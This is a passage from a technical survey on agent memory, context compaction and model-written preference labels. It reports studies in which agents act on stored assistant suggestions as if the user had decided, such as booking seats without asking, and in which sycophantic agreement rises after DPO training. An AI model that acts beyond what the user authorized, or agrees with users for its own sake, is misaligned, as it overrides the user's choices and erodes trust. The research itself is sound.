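Wang and colleagues store the user's constraints separately instead of relying on the summary to preserve them. Each time the user sends a message, a small language model checks it for instructions that should last. Its input also includes the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret something like "do that going forward", and the constraints it has already found, so that it doesn't repeat them. It adds each new constraint to a list outside the conversation. During compaction, the software attaches this list to the end of the summary.

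The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation. The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b choose between two responses, only one of which respected the constraint. It chose correctly 93.4% to 96.3% of the time with the list, but only about 54% of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing. Even with the full conversation and no compaction, it was right only 59% to 71% of the time. Newer models may handle long conversations better, but a reminder close to the next action seems to help even when the original message is still in the conversation.

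The method may work less well on constraints like Yue's. The constraints in these tests opened with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognize. The extractor keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user moves on to an unrelated question. Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to", concerned a single task, so the extractor might well have discarded it. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the extractor on the 126 constraints from real requests.

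The extractor also only adds to its list. If Yue had later approved the deletions, the ban would have stayed on the list and might have blocked an action she wanted. Each entry is the model's one-sentence paraphrase of what the user said, so if the paraphrase is wrong, the model's guess could be treated as the user's instruction. The extractor saves a short quotation from the user's message with each entry, and the software would do better to attach that quotation.

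A better list reduces the need to ask the user but doesn't remove it. If the system keeps 95% of constraints and 30% of users set one, there is still a 2.1% chance that the user set a constraint when the list is empty. With the harms assumed for Ruth's email, acting without asking would then have an expected harm of 0.021 × 20 = 0.42, about twice that of asking. So after compaction, an agent should check the user's original messages or ask before doing something it can't undo. Inspect and TanStack both keep the full conversation outside the model's input, which makes this check possible.

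The user could also catch the mistake if the software showed them the summary. *Session Compaction*, benbrandt's proposal for the protocol that connects coding agents to text editors, would have agents report when compaction starts and finishes, and would let them display the summary. If Ruth saw "Next step: email the report to the team", she could put her condition back before the assistant acted on it. But this would help only if the assistant waited for her to read it, and most of the compactions in the Washington recordings began while the agent was working on its own.

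## Keeping suggestions and inferences from becoming the user's decisions in memory

Summaries often drop conditions the user set. Memory software can also make the opposite mistake and store decisions the user never made, and its entries may affect conversations months later.

In March, Ruth asks her assistant to find a flight to Lyon. It lists two flights and suggests an aisle seat. She types "Take the 9:40, please" and doesn't mention the seat. That night the memory software reads the conversation and stores "User prefers aisle seats." In June, another agent finds the entry while booking a flight for her and chooses an aisle seat without asking.

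The agent had to pick some seat, and an aisle seat was a reasonable guess. But the entry looked like Ruth's own preference, so the agent had no reason to check with her or mention the choice. After a year of such bookings, Ruth's travel history will be mostly aisle seats, and software that infers preferences from behavior will find plenty of evidence for an idea that came from the assistant.

### A true claim without permission

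Ruth's entry is an authority upgrade, because it implies a use that the claim's source did not permit. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, the permitted uses and the implied uses might be

$$\Pi(\ell^{\star})=\{\text{offer an aisle seat}\},\qquad \widehat{\Pi}(m)=\{\text{offer an aisle seat},\ \text{book one without asking}\}.$$

The entry would be an upgrade even if the claim were true. Ruth may well love aisle seats, but she never chose one in the March conversation. For each claim, Zhan and colleagues therefore separately record the passage that establishes what it says and any passage in which the user authorizes its use.

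The authority label $\ell^{\star}$ records who established the complete claim, even if someone else repeats it later. If Ruth had typed "aisle, please" and the assistant had confirmed it, the choice would still be hers. If the assistant had suggested seat 12C and she had replied that she likes sitting near the front, her remark would support part of the suggestion but would not authorize seat 12C.

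### The same claim from different speakers

Zhan and colleagues built a test called AuthMem-Bench to measure how often memory software makes this mistake. They started with 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone service, and made seven pairs of conversations from each, one for each kind of upgrade. The conversations in a pair contain the same claim and differ only in its source. In one pair, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user names no city, but the airline's lookup tool returns a third-party report that the user lives there.

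The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on these 350 pairs, using each set with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They adapted five sets from existing memory tools (two versions of Mem0, plus LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) and wrote two themselves. Another model judged whether each stored entry hid the claim's real source. Two further models checked 8,686 of its judgments, including many doubtful ones, and outvoted it on 253.

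Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions, stored none of its 350 unauthorized claims, so it had nothing to upgrade.

How serious this looks depends on the denominator. Across all combinations, the systems had 17,150 chances to store an unauthorized claim. They stored 4,456 and upgraded 3,052 of those, which is 17.8% of all the claims but 68.5% of the stored ones. In the lower figure, forgetting a claim counts as a success, and the systems forgot many claims, storing only 61.5% of those that users had made themselves.

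Adding up the published counts for individual methods shows how much the choice of denominator can hide:

| Writing instructions | Unauthorized claims stored | Upgraded, as a share of all claims | Upgraded, as a share of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Mem0, told to leave out provenance | 419 of 2,450 | 16.4% | 95.7% |
| Newer Mem0, told to attribute information correctly | 837 of 2,450 | 17.1% | 50.1% |
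| LangMem, told to mark uncertain or reported claims | 831 of 2,450 | 16.0% | 47.3% |
| All seven methods | 4,456 of 17,150 | 17.8% | 68.5% |

Among the first three methods, the instructions that left out provenance almost always hid a claim's source once the claim was in memory, while the other two did so about half the time. This difference doesn't show up in the share of all claims, by which the three methods look equally safe.

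In the pairs closest to Ruth's case, the assistant proposes a lasting choice and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. The systems stored 671 of 2,450 such suggestions and recorded 318 of those as the user's decisions, which is 13.0% of all the suggestions and 47.4% of those stored. When users stated the same choice themselves, the systems stored it 95.1% of the time. So the models treated unanswered suggestions differently from decisions, mostly by not storing them. They did worse with procedures from outside sources, turning 85.5% of those they stored into standing rules.

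### Source-aware writing

Better instructions reduce upgrades. In a controlled comparison, the researchers marked the claim in each conversation and required the model to store it. This raised upgrades from 21.6% of all unauthorized claims to 55.8%, because the models now stored claims they would otherwise have left out. When the researchers also told the models to preserve who had said something, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the models stored nearly as many claims as before.

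The result still varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of the claims under these instructions, and GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 29.7%. A real memory system also can't mark in advance which claims matter.

### What later agents do with an entry

Even careful wording in a memory entry may not stop an agent from acting on it. In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues wrote the memory entries themselves and gave seven models a task missing one necessary detail, which the agent could find only in memory. They counted how often each agent acted on the detail with and without the user's authorization.

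| What the agent read | Unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions, assistant suggestions only | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 68.0% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 40.6% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with its source in words | 40.5% | 62.6% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 17.7% | 53.9% |
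| Both the source in words and the label | 2.7% | 11.7% | 53.9% |

When entries contained only the claim, agents acted on about half of them, whether or not the user had authorized them. The text was the same in both cases, so agents could hardly tell them apart. A general warning made agents act less often in both cases, so it prevented wanted actions as well as unwanted ones.

Naming the source in the text did surprisingly little to stop agents from acting on assistant suggestions. The suggestions concerned low-risk profile settings, which may have made the agents more likely to act. A label worked much better, probably because it came with an explanation of what each kind of entry could be used for. Even with both safeguards, agents acted on more than one in ten unauthorized suggestions, so for consequential actions the software should enforce the label instead of relying on the agent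 to follow it.

### Adding the labels automatically

In the researchers' complete system, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. Qwen3.7-Max then read the original conversation and picked the message that most directly established each entry. Ordinary code labeled each entry according to that message's role, so no model decided how much authority an entry had. Gemini 3.1 Pro then carried out the tasks.

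Without labels, the system took the unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases, or 16.9%. With automatic labels, it took none and completed 140 authorized tasks instead of 139. Among the 50 assistant suggestions, unauthorized actions fell from five to none. On the 70 pairs that the researchers had not used to choose models, unauthorized actions fell from ten to none, and the system completed 20 authorized tasks both with and without labels.

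The 350 pairs came from only 50 conversations, so the results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Task success was also low, at 40%. The system had never stored 94 of the 350 authorized claims, so labels couldn't help with those. In another 116 cases, the claim was in memory but the agent still didn't complete the task correctly.

The automatic labels agreed with a reference model's labels on 98.7% of 4,453 entries, but this average mostly reflects claims users made themselves. Only 19 entries came from the assistant, and the system labeled four of them as authorized by the user. None of these errors led to an unauthorized action in the test. Nineteen entries are too few for a reliable error rate, but developers should measure accuracy on assistant suggestions separately.

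### What the controlled design leaves untested

In AuthMem-Bench, the user either states a claim in full or never reacts to it. Real users also say "maybe", agree to half of a suggestion, or tap a ready-made reply. The labels depend on the role assigned to each message, so if the software has recorded an accepted suggestion or an invented approval as a user turn, the resulting memory entry will count as authorized.

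Each conversation went through only one round of memory writing, and the agent then received every stored entry. A real product merges new entries with old ones for months and retrieves only some of them. Twenty of the 50 conversations were synthetic, each combination ran once, and the researchers tested adapted instructions rather than the complete commercial products. They also planted every claim, so their percentages don't measure how often such claims occur in ordinary use.

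*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by 80 users. A keyword search found that only 4% came from a user's request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Most of the donated memories were accurate even though few were requested. A language model rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from the user's context, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

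That context included the system's own earlier memories, which could have made the new ones look better supported than they were. The effect seems small, though, since the average rating only fell from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the judge saw just the user's messages from the same conversation. The judge also rated some memories too low because it couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

At these rates, a user with 32 memories, about the average among people who had any, would have around three with weak support or none. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. In another, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, and it stored the new job as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user hadn't mentioned that job in that message, so ChatGPT had probably chosen it.

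### Storing inferences apart from facts

Some designs try to prevent this by storing different kinds of entries separately. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) uses four stores: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, its opinions, and neutral summaries of people and things. One of the paper's examples, "I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking", belongs with the agent's experiences. An aisle-seat suggestion stored there would remain something the assistant did. The opinions carry confidence scores that change with new evidence, but they are still the agent's beliefs. High confidence in a belief about Ruth doesn't mean she has given permission. None of the four stores is reserved for what the user has endorsed.

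*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates raw evidence, cues for finding it, and claims, and lets only claims with supporting evidence count as facts. This should reduce inventions like the Nirvana entry, but the method was designed to produce correct answers, and a well-supported claim can still lack the user's permission.

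*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose records have four fields: the claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. The scope can limit an order for oat milk to "this delivery only", and the status can mark a preference as active, superseded by a newer one, or retracted at the user's request. The system rebuilds the records from the original conversations whenever the history or the request changes, so it avoids repeatedly rewriting notes, a process in which a model's habits gradually replace what the user said. However, the researchers didn't check the facts in the records they used to train the record-writing model, so a record may cite evidence that doesn't support its claim.

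According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), its software now stores facts that the agent generates, including recommendations, "with equal weight". This makes sense because if an assistant tells Ruth that it has booked her flight for March 3, it should remember doing so. On one benchmark, Mem0's score for recalling what the assistant said rose from 46.4 to 98.2. A system can safely keep everything the assistant says as long as each entry still shows who said it.

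OpenAI's coding agent Codex stores supporting evidence with its memory entries. OpenAI's *Memories* advises users to treat the memory files as "generated state". *Memory Writing Agent*, a reposted copy of the Codex instructions, warns against turning the assistant's proposals into lasting memory.

### What memory benchmarks reward

Most tests of memory check whether entries are correct and useful, and few check whether the user authorized them. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares what a system stores with about 15,000 annotated memories, and scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. In one of its examples, a user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant calls them Linda and Mark, and the system stores Mark. The benchmark catches this because the name is wrong, but if the assistant had guessed Joseph, the entry would probably have passed.

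*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to score the stages separately. When given the correct memories, 20 models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, the open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the proprietary ones 57.4%. A low final score alone wouldn't have shown that the problem was mostly in the memory stages.

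Lu and colleagues use two further benchmarks, which concern changing preferences. PersonaMem-v2 tests systems with questions about long histories in which people change their minds or ask the assistant to forget something. In VitaBench 2.0, agents order deliveries or book travel according to preferences that users only implied. An agent can therefore score well by acting on a correct guess, but AuthMem-Bench would count this as a failure if the user had never endorsed the guess. A developer who tests only for accuracy may select the system that most readily acts on guesses.

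### A model memory record

*Voice Agents* (2026) recommends that a memory entry with consequences record whom it concerns, its source, its timing and its revision history. In Ruth's case, an expiry date and a record of whether the user had endorsed the entry would also have helped. The table shows what the software could have stored in March, and how the record would have changed if the June agent had asked about the seat first.

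| Field | After the March conversation | After Ruth answers in June |
|---|---|---|
| User's exact words | "Take the 9:40, please." (message 14, typed; no mention of seats) | "Aisle if it's over three hours, otherwise I don't mind." (message 6, typed) |
| Inferred claim | Ruth may like aisle seats | Ruth wants an aisle seat on flights of over three hours |
| Source | The assistant's suggestion in message 13 | Ruth, answering the assistant's question in message 5 |
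| Endorsement | None; she didn't respond to the suggestion | Stated by Ruth on June 2 |
| Scope | Ruth's own flights; an agent may offer an aisle seat but must ask before booking one | Ruth's own flights of over three hours; an agent may book without asking |
| Expiry | September 3, or when Ruth next chooses a seat | After one year, or when Ruth chooses differently |
| Revision history | Written by the memory model on March 3 | Replaces the March 3 record, which stays on file as superseded |

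A model can draft the claim and propose its scope. The software should copy the quotation and the source from the conversation log and confirm that the quotation matches a message the user typed. Only an action by the user should change the endorsement field, and permission to act without asking should depend on that field.

These fields also have to be preserved when the software merges entries. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* compares the total support for entries before and after each merge, and copies over verbatim any entry that the model leaves out. The same check could cover endorsements, so that merging a suggestion with a decision never increases the number of endorsed claims.

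The June agent can still choose the aisle if it can't reach Ruth and the airline's website requires a seat selection. It should tell her and record the choice as its own, so that no later program counts the booking as evidence of what she likes.

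## Training on preference labels written by a model

While a wrong memory entry about Ruth's seat affects only her bookings, a preference label can affect everyone who uses the trained model. Almost none of those people helped choose the label, and when a model writes it, the label may be a guess about what all of them want.

### How a guess becomes a training label

Suppose a company wants its assistant to write better cover emails for reports. It samples two emails from the current model for the same request. One has three sentences, and the other adds a warm paragraph about the team's hard work. The company gives both to a judge, a language model prompted to compare responses, along with the written principle "choose the email that a busy manager would find more useful." The judge picks the longer email, so the software labels it "chosen" and the shorter one "rejected".

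With enough pairs, the company can train a reward model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model's settings $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means reducing the loss

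$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The loss depends on three pieces of text per pair, not on who made the choice, so replacing a person's label with an identical one from a model produces the same reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model, uses a loss of the same form. A developer could give human labels more weight, but only if the dataset still records which labels came from people.

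The method dates from 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. People still labeled responses for helpfulness, but a model labeled them for harmlessness, following written principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For summarization and helpful dialogue, human evaluators showed no statistically significant preference between the results, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

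A year later, Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had a single model write and grade responses, trained it on its own grades, and repeated the process. This can improve a model, since recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. But the grades, like the assistant's note about Ruth's report, add no evidence about what people want.

### Applying a rule, predicting a choice, or replacing people

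A model-written label may or may not be a guess about what users prefer, depending on what the developer asked the judge to do. If the question is "Does this email mention an individual's missed target?", the judge only checks whether the email breaks a rule that people chose, so the label is not such a guess. The judge may make mistakes, but anyone can find them by reading the email.

When a model is asked which email a busy manager would prefer, its answer is a prediction. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) looks for grading criteria that best approximate human preferences, and explicitly uses a capable language model in place of the "ideal preference model". This may work well, but the criteria then approximate that model's predictions of what people want.

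The boundary between the two isn't sharp. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves so much to the judge that applying it is mostly prediction. People also don't always write the rules alone. The constitution by Askell and colleagues, which is used in Claude's training, lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

A developer can also use a model's labels in place of human ones without saying so. These labels may be no worse than openly model-written ones, but people who later use the dataset won't know to discount them. Unlike labels made by applying a narrow written rule, labels that predict people's choices or silently replace them present a guess as a preference, at least once the data reach a training program that receives only "chosen" and "rejected".

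### How developers describe their labels

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the data used in the DPO stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. In 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser from the responses of 23 open models. Another 125,000 were made by a rule that pairs a response with a worse one from a weaker model, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. The description doesn't mention a person choosing between responses in any of the three groups.

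*Olmo 3* (2025) openly presents its DPO stage as a way to improve the model's abilities by contrasting pairs of responses, whereas earlier work had mainly treated this kind of training as a way to match human values. On that account, "preferred" is just an old name for one response in each pair. The training can still change how a model responds to users. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with users for its own sake, more than doubled after the DPO stage. The GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than the rule-based pairs alone, so the judge doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

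In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people label "gold" pairs and language models label "silver" pairs after seeing similar gold examples. They trained the reward model on silver data and tested it against gold data, a sensible use of limited human labels. This stage produced about a million pairs. A second, fully automatic stage processed tens of millions more, and the final training set had 26 million. Even if people had checked every pair from the first stage, that would be only about 4% of the total.

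The automatic stage keeps an existing label without further checks if the reward model's confidence in that label is high enough. This probably removes many careless labels, but a label that repeats the reward model's own mistake will also pass.

In other projects, human choices are only one part of the reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines agreement with human comparisons of reports, a format check, and a quality score from a model. The paper states that only the first is based directly on human comparisons.

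When researchers reuse a dataset, their descriptions can omit whether a person or a model wrote the preference labels. UltraFeedback's original paper has "Scaled AI Feedback" in its title, but *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes the dataset only as aggregating "preference annotations". *OpenRubrics* also describes a dataset named Synthetic-IF as "human preference judgments". That may be accurate, since the requests could be synthetic and the choices human, but an auditor should check the original documentation before relying on the description.

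The largest companies disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without saying who expressed the preferences. It also mentions synthetic data from language models and user feedback from thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, and says experienced professionals helped create examples of real work. It doesn't mention preference labels. Both companies were filling in the same European Union form, which has no question about who labeled the data, so these gaps aren't evidence of concealment. But because of them, outsiders can't work out what share of the labels came from humans.

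### Judges that favor related models

Several studies have found that judges' errors lean in one direction, though measuring the lean is harder than it looks.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own responses. How much more often a judge picks its own family than the others is a misleading measure of bias, because it also depends on the quality of the responses. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mostly because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse.

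The researchers kept the responses the same and changed the judge. Every model family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. The effect didn't shrink when they accounted for the choices of two human annotators on a subset of the pairs. Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers used older models in compressed form, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

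*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten newer judges. In raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own output 0.86 points higher on average than other models' output, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. This study concerns a model's own output and the other concerns its family's, so their results don't contradict each other. Both show that a judge can seem biased merely because some responses are better.

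A panel of different judges reduces family bias but can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges' ratings of a model's behavior also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

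A judge's preferences can also pass into another model and then come back as a good score. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set, and used the same three models to judge the students. Their score compares how often a student wins under its own teacher and under the other teacher. For two equally good students, it is

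$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}}+w_{\text{other}}},$$

where $w$ is the student's win rate under each judge. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%, about what results if each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero.

The judges could rarely recognize their own students' work, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. A simple trained classifier identified the correct student 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had picked up traces of their teachers' style. Rewriting the responses to remove habits of style or formatting reduced the score in the pairs where it had been high.

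In another experiment, they first trained a student on human-written answers and then used the teachers only to choose between pairs of responses. The score fell to 5.2%. Labeling alone therefore transfers much less of a teacher's taste than writing the answers does, at least in a single round of training.

### Annotators who ask a model

A dataset of human labels may also contain labels written by a model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated, using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

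That was a writing task, which chatbots are unusually well suited to, and the estimate is weak evidence of how often people in 2026 ask a model to choose between two responses. Such use would also be harder to detect, because an annotator who only clicks A or B leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

Some developers now openly let annotators use language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues allowed their annotators to consult search engines and language models but forbade them to rely completely on a model, and they still count the result as "human annotation". This seems reasonable when a person asks a model to run some code and then decides which answer is correct. It seems much less reasonable when the person has to decide which of two emails reads better, because the model's opinion may then be the only one the annotator has.

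Hidden use also spoils the most common test of a model judge, which is to compare its labels with human ones. Suppose the judge agrees with people 70% of the time. If 40% of the "human" labels secretly come from the same model and always match it, the measured agreement is

$$0.60\times 0.70+0.40\times 1=0.82.$$

The judge would look much better than it is, and the error would grow as more annotators relied on the model.

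### What repeated selection optimizes

A developer may train a model on selected outputs, generate new ones from the improved model, and select again. Users of image generators do some of the selecting when they pick one of four pictures to enlarge and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effect of repeating this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

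In each round, the model produces $K$ candidates and somebody picks one, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model learns only from the winners. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the model produces $x$ in round $t$, then for large $K$

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}.$$

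The loop therefore maximizes the selector's score $r$, even though nobody wrote the score down or trained a reward model. Ordinary RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. After $t$ rounds, the loop behaves like RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the penalty weakens every round. The average score rises fastest while outputs still differ in score. Eventually only the top-scoring outputs remain, and the outputs lost include many that people would have been happy with.

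The proof refers to human preferences, but $r$ represents the preferences of whatever does the selecting. In the paper's image experiments, a classifier did the selecting. When selection favored airplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another test, selection favored pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. Some kinds of picture still became much more common than others, presumably because the classifier identified them more confidently.

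*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes a model judge's score as $R_{\text{AI}}(x)=R^*(x)+\delta(x)$, the true value plus a bias. After $t$ rounds, the exponent contains $t\,\delta(x)$, so even a small bias builds up. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, a judge from the same model family multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.31. If a model produces two equally good styles equally often, and a judge with that bias picks the winner of each pair, then after ten rounds of training on the winners, 80% of the output would be in the judge's preferred style, though no single round would have moved the share by more than about 3.4 percentage points.

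Mixing in other data changes the result. If half of each round's training data came from a fixed collection with equal amounts of both styles, the favored style would settle at 53%. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts real images with one part selected images, the kinds of picture stayed about equally common, and the average score still rose. They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the mixture, where $K$ is the number of candidates people choose from. This limit is half for two candidates and a quarter for four.

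Saved output from the first version of the model can replace real reference data and still keep the loop stable, but around that model's original guesses. Stability therefore does not show that training still reflects what people want.

### What happens to minority preferences

A judge can erase a minority's preference in a single round without making any obvious mistake. Suppose 70% of managers prefer the short email and 30% the long one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on labels from many managers learns a score difference of 0.85, which reproduces the 70:30 split. A judge that always picks the more popular email will choose the short one every time. A reward model trained on the judge's labels learns that the long email almost never wins, and the score difference grows as large as training allows.

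This judge agrees with a randomly chosen manager 70% of the time, which is the highest score anyone could get on an accuracy test from the two emails alone. If the judge can accurately estimate how managers would split between the emails, recording that estimate would preserve more information than recording only the winner.

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that repeated selection makes the problem worse. They selected images using two different preferences in turn, applying one for a share $q$ of the selections. They proved that if the two preferences differ enough, both can persist, each with a share of the output close to its share of the selections.

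In their experiments with ten kinds of image, balance mattered a great deal. Their measure of variety, entropy, can be converted into the number of equally common kinds that would be just as varied:

| Who selects the images | Variety of the output, in equally common kinds |
|---|---|
| One preference | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two preferences, 50% each | 3.0 |
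| Five preferences, 20% each | 5.4 |

A preference that controlled 30% of the selections thus had almost no lasting effect on variety. This is consistent with the theory, because its guarantee for a 30% minority no longer holds once that minority gives the majority's favorites at least 30% of the weight it gives its own. People who prefer the long email but often accept the short one could easily meet that condition. The selectors here were classifiers applied to small images, so the cutoff for written responses may be quite different.

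People's preferences can also shift toward what the model produces, as the experiments with biased writing assistants showed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this shift to the theory by having users' tastes move a little toward the model's average output after every round. With no outside data, any output with a large enough early lead can take over completely, and users come to prefer it. They then choose that output, even though a different starting point would have led them to prefer another.

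Training with enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but how much is enough remains unclear. For one moderate setting of how sharply users choose, and with their tastes held fixed, the paper's bound guarantees a single outcome only when less than 1% of the training data is selected output. This bound covers the worst case, and real systems can probably tolerate far more selected output.

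### When model labels are good enough

Still, there are good reasons to use model labels. They are cheap, and human labels have many faults too. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT classify 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot responses more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

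Mixed datasets can also improve predictions of human choices. On a benchmark of real human preferences, one of Liu, Zeng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models scored 70.6%, against 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge and 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models of the standard type they compared. A reward model trained on a few thousand careful human labels might well have done worse.

It is less clear that models are more consistent than people. ChatGPT agreed with itself more often than trained annotators agreed with each other, but that compares one judge asked twice with two separate people. Models also contradict themselves. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 5% to 9% of evaluations, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

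The order of the responses can matter even more. In the tests by Awuni and colleagues, judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places. Random errors can't explain this, because if a judge independently gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, the two verdicts differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is at most 50%. Averaging the two orders removes the preference for a position, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie.

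None of these general results can establish whether the labels in a particular dataset are good. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that reward models that improved from about 80% to over 90% on one popular benchmark didn't consistently improve on seven newer ones. A developer who wants to rely on model labels needs checks on the dataset itself:

| Claim about the labels | Check that would support it | Weaker evidence to be wary of |
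|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other | Several experts label the same random sample without seeing the judge's answers | A high score on a public benchmark |
| The judge is consistent | Verdicts stay the same when the responses swap places | The same prompt gives the same answer twice |
| The judge doesn't favor related models | Judges from other families label the same pairs | The judge's own family doesn't win unusually often |
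| The comparison labels are human | Annotators work under observation, or software records how they reached each choice | The instructions forbid using a model |
| The labels represent different users | Agreement is similar within each group of users | High agreement overall |

The first check can give disappointing results. Two of the researchers who labeled responses for Awuni and colleagues gave the same answer on 66.5% of 400 pairs. The panel of judges matched them on only 57.1% of the pairs where they agreed, which were probably the easier ones. Newer judges may do considerably better, but the developer has to measure whether they do.

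Sample size limits what such a check can show. With 400 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If only 40 of those pairs come from managers who like long emails, the margin for that group is about 12 points.

A developer should also sort the disagreements by direction, because two judges with the same agreement rate can affect training differently. Two judges might each match the experts on 800 of 1,000 pairs. The first judge's 200 errors favor the longer response about half the time, so they mostly add noise to the reward model's scores. If 190 of the second judge's errors favor the longer response, training on its labels will teach the assistant to pad its emails.

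## Training and testing with simulated users

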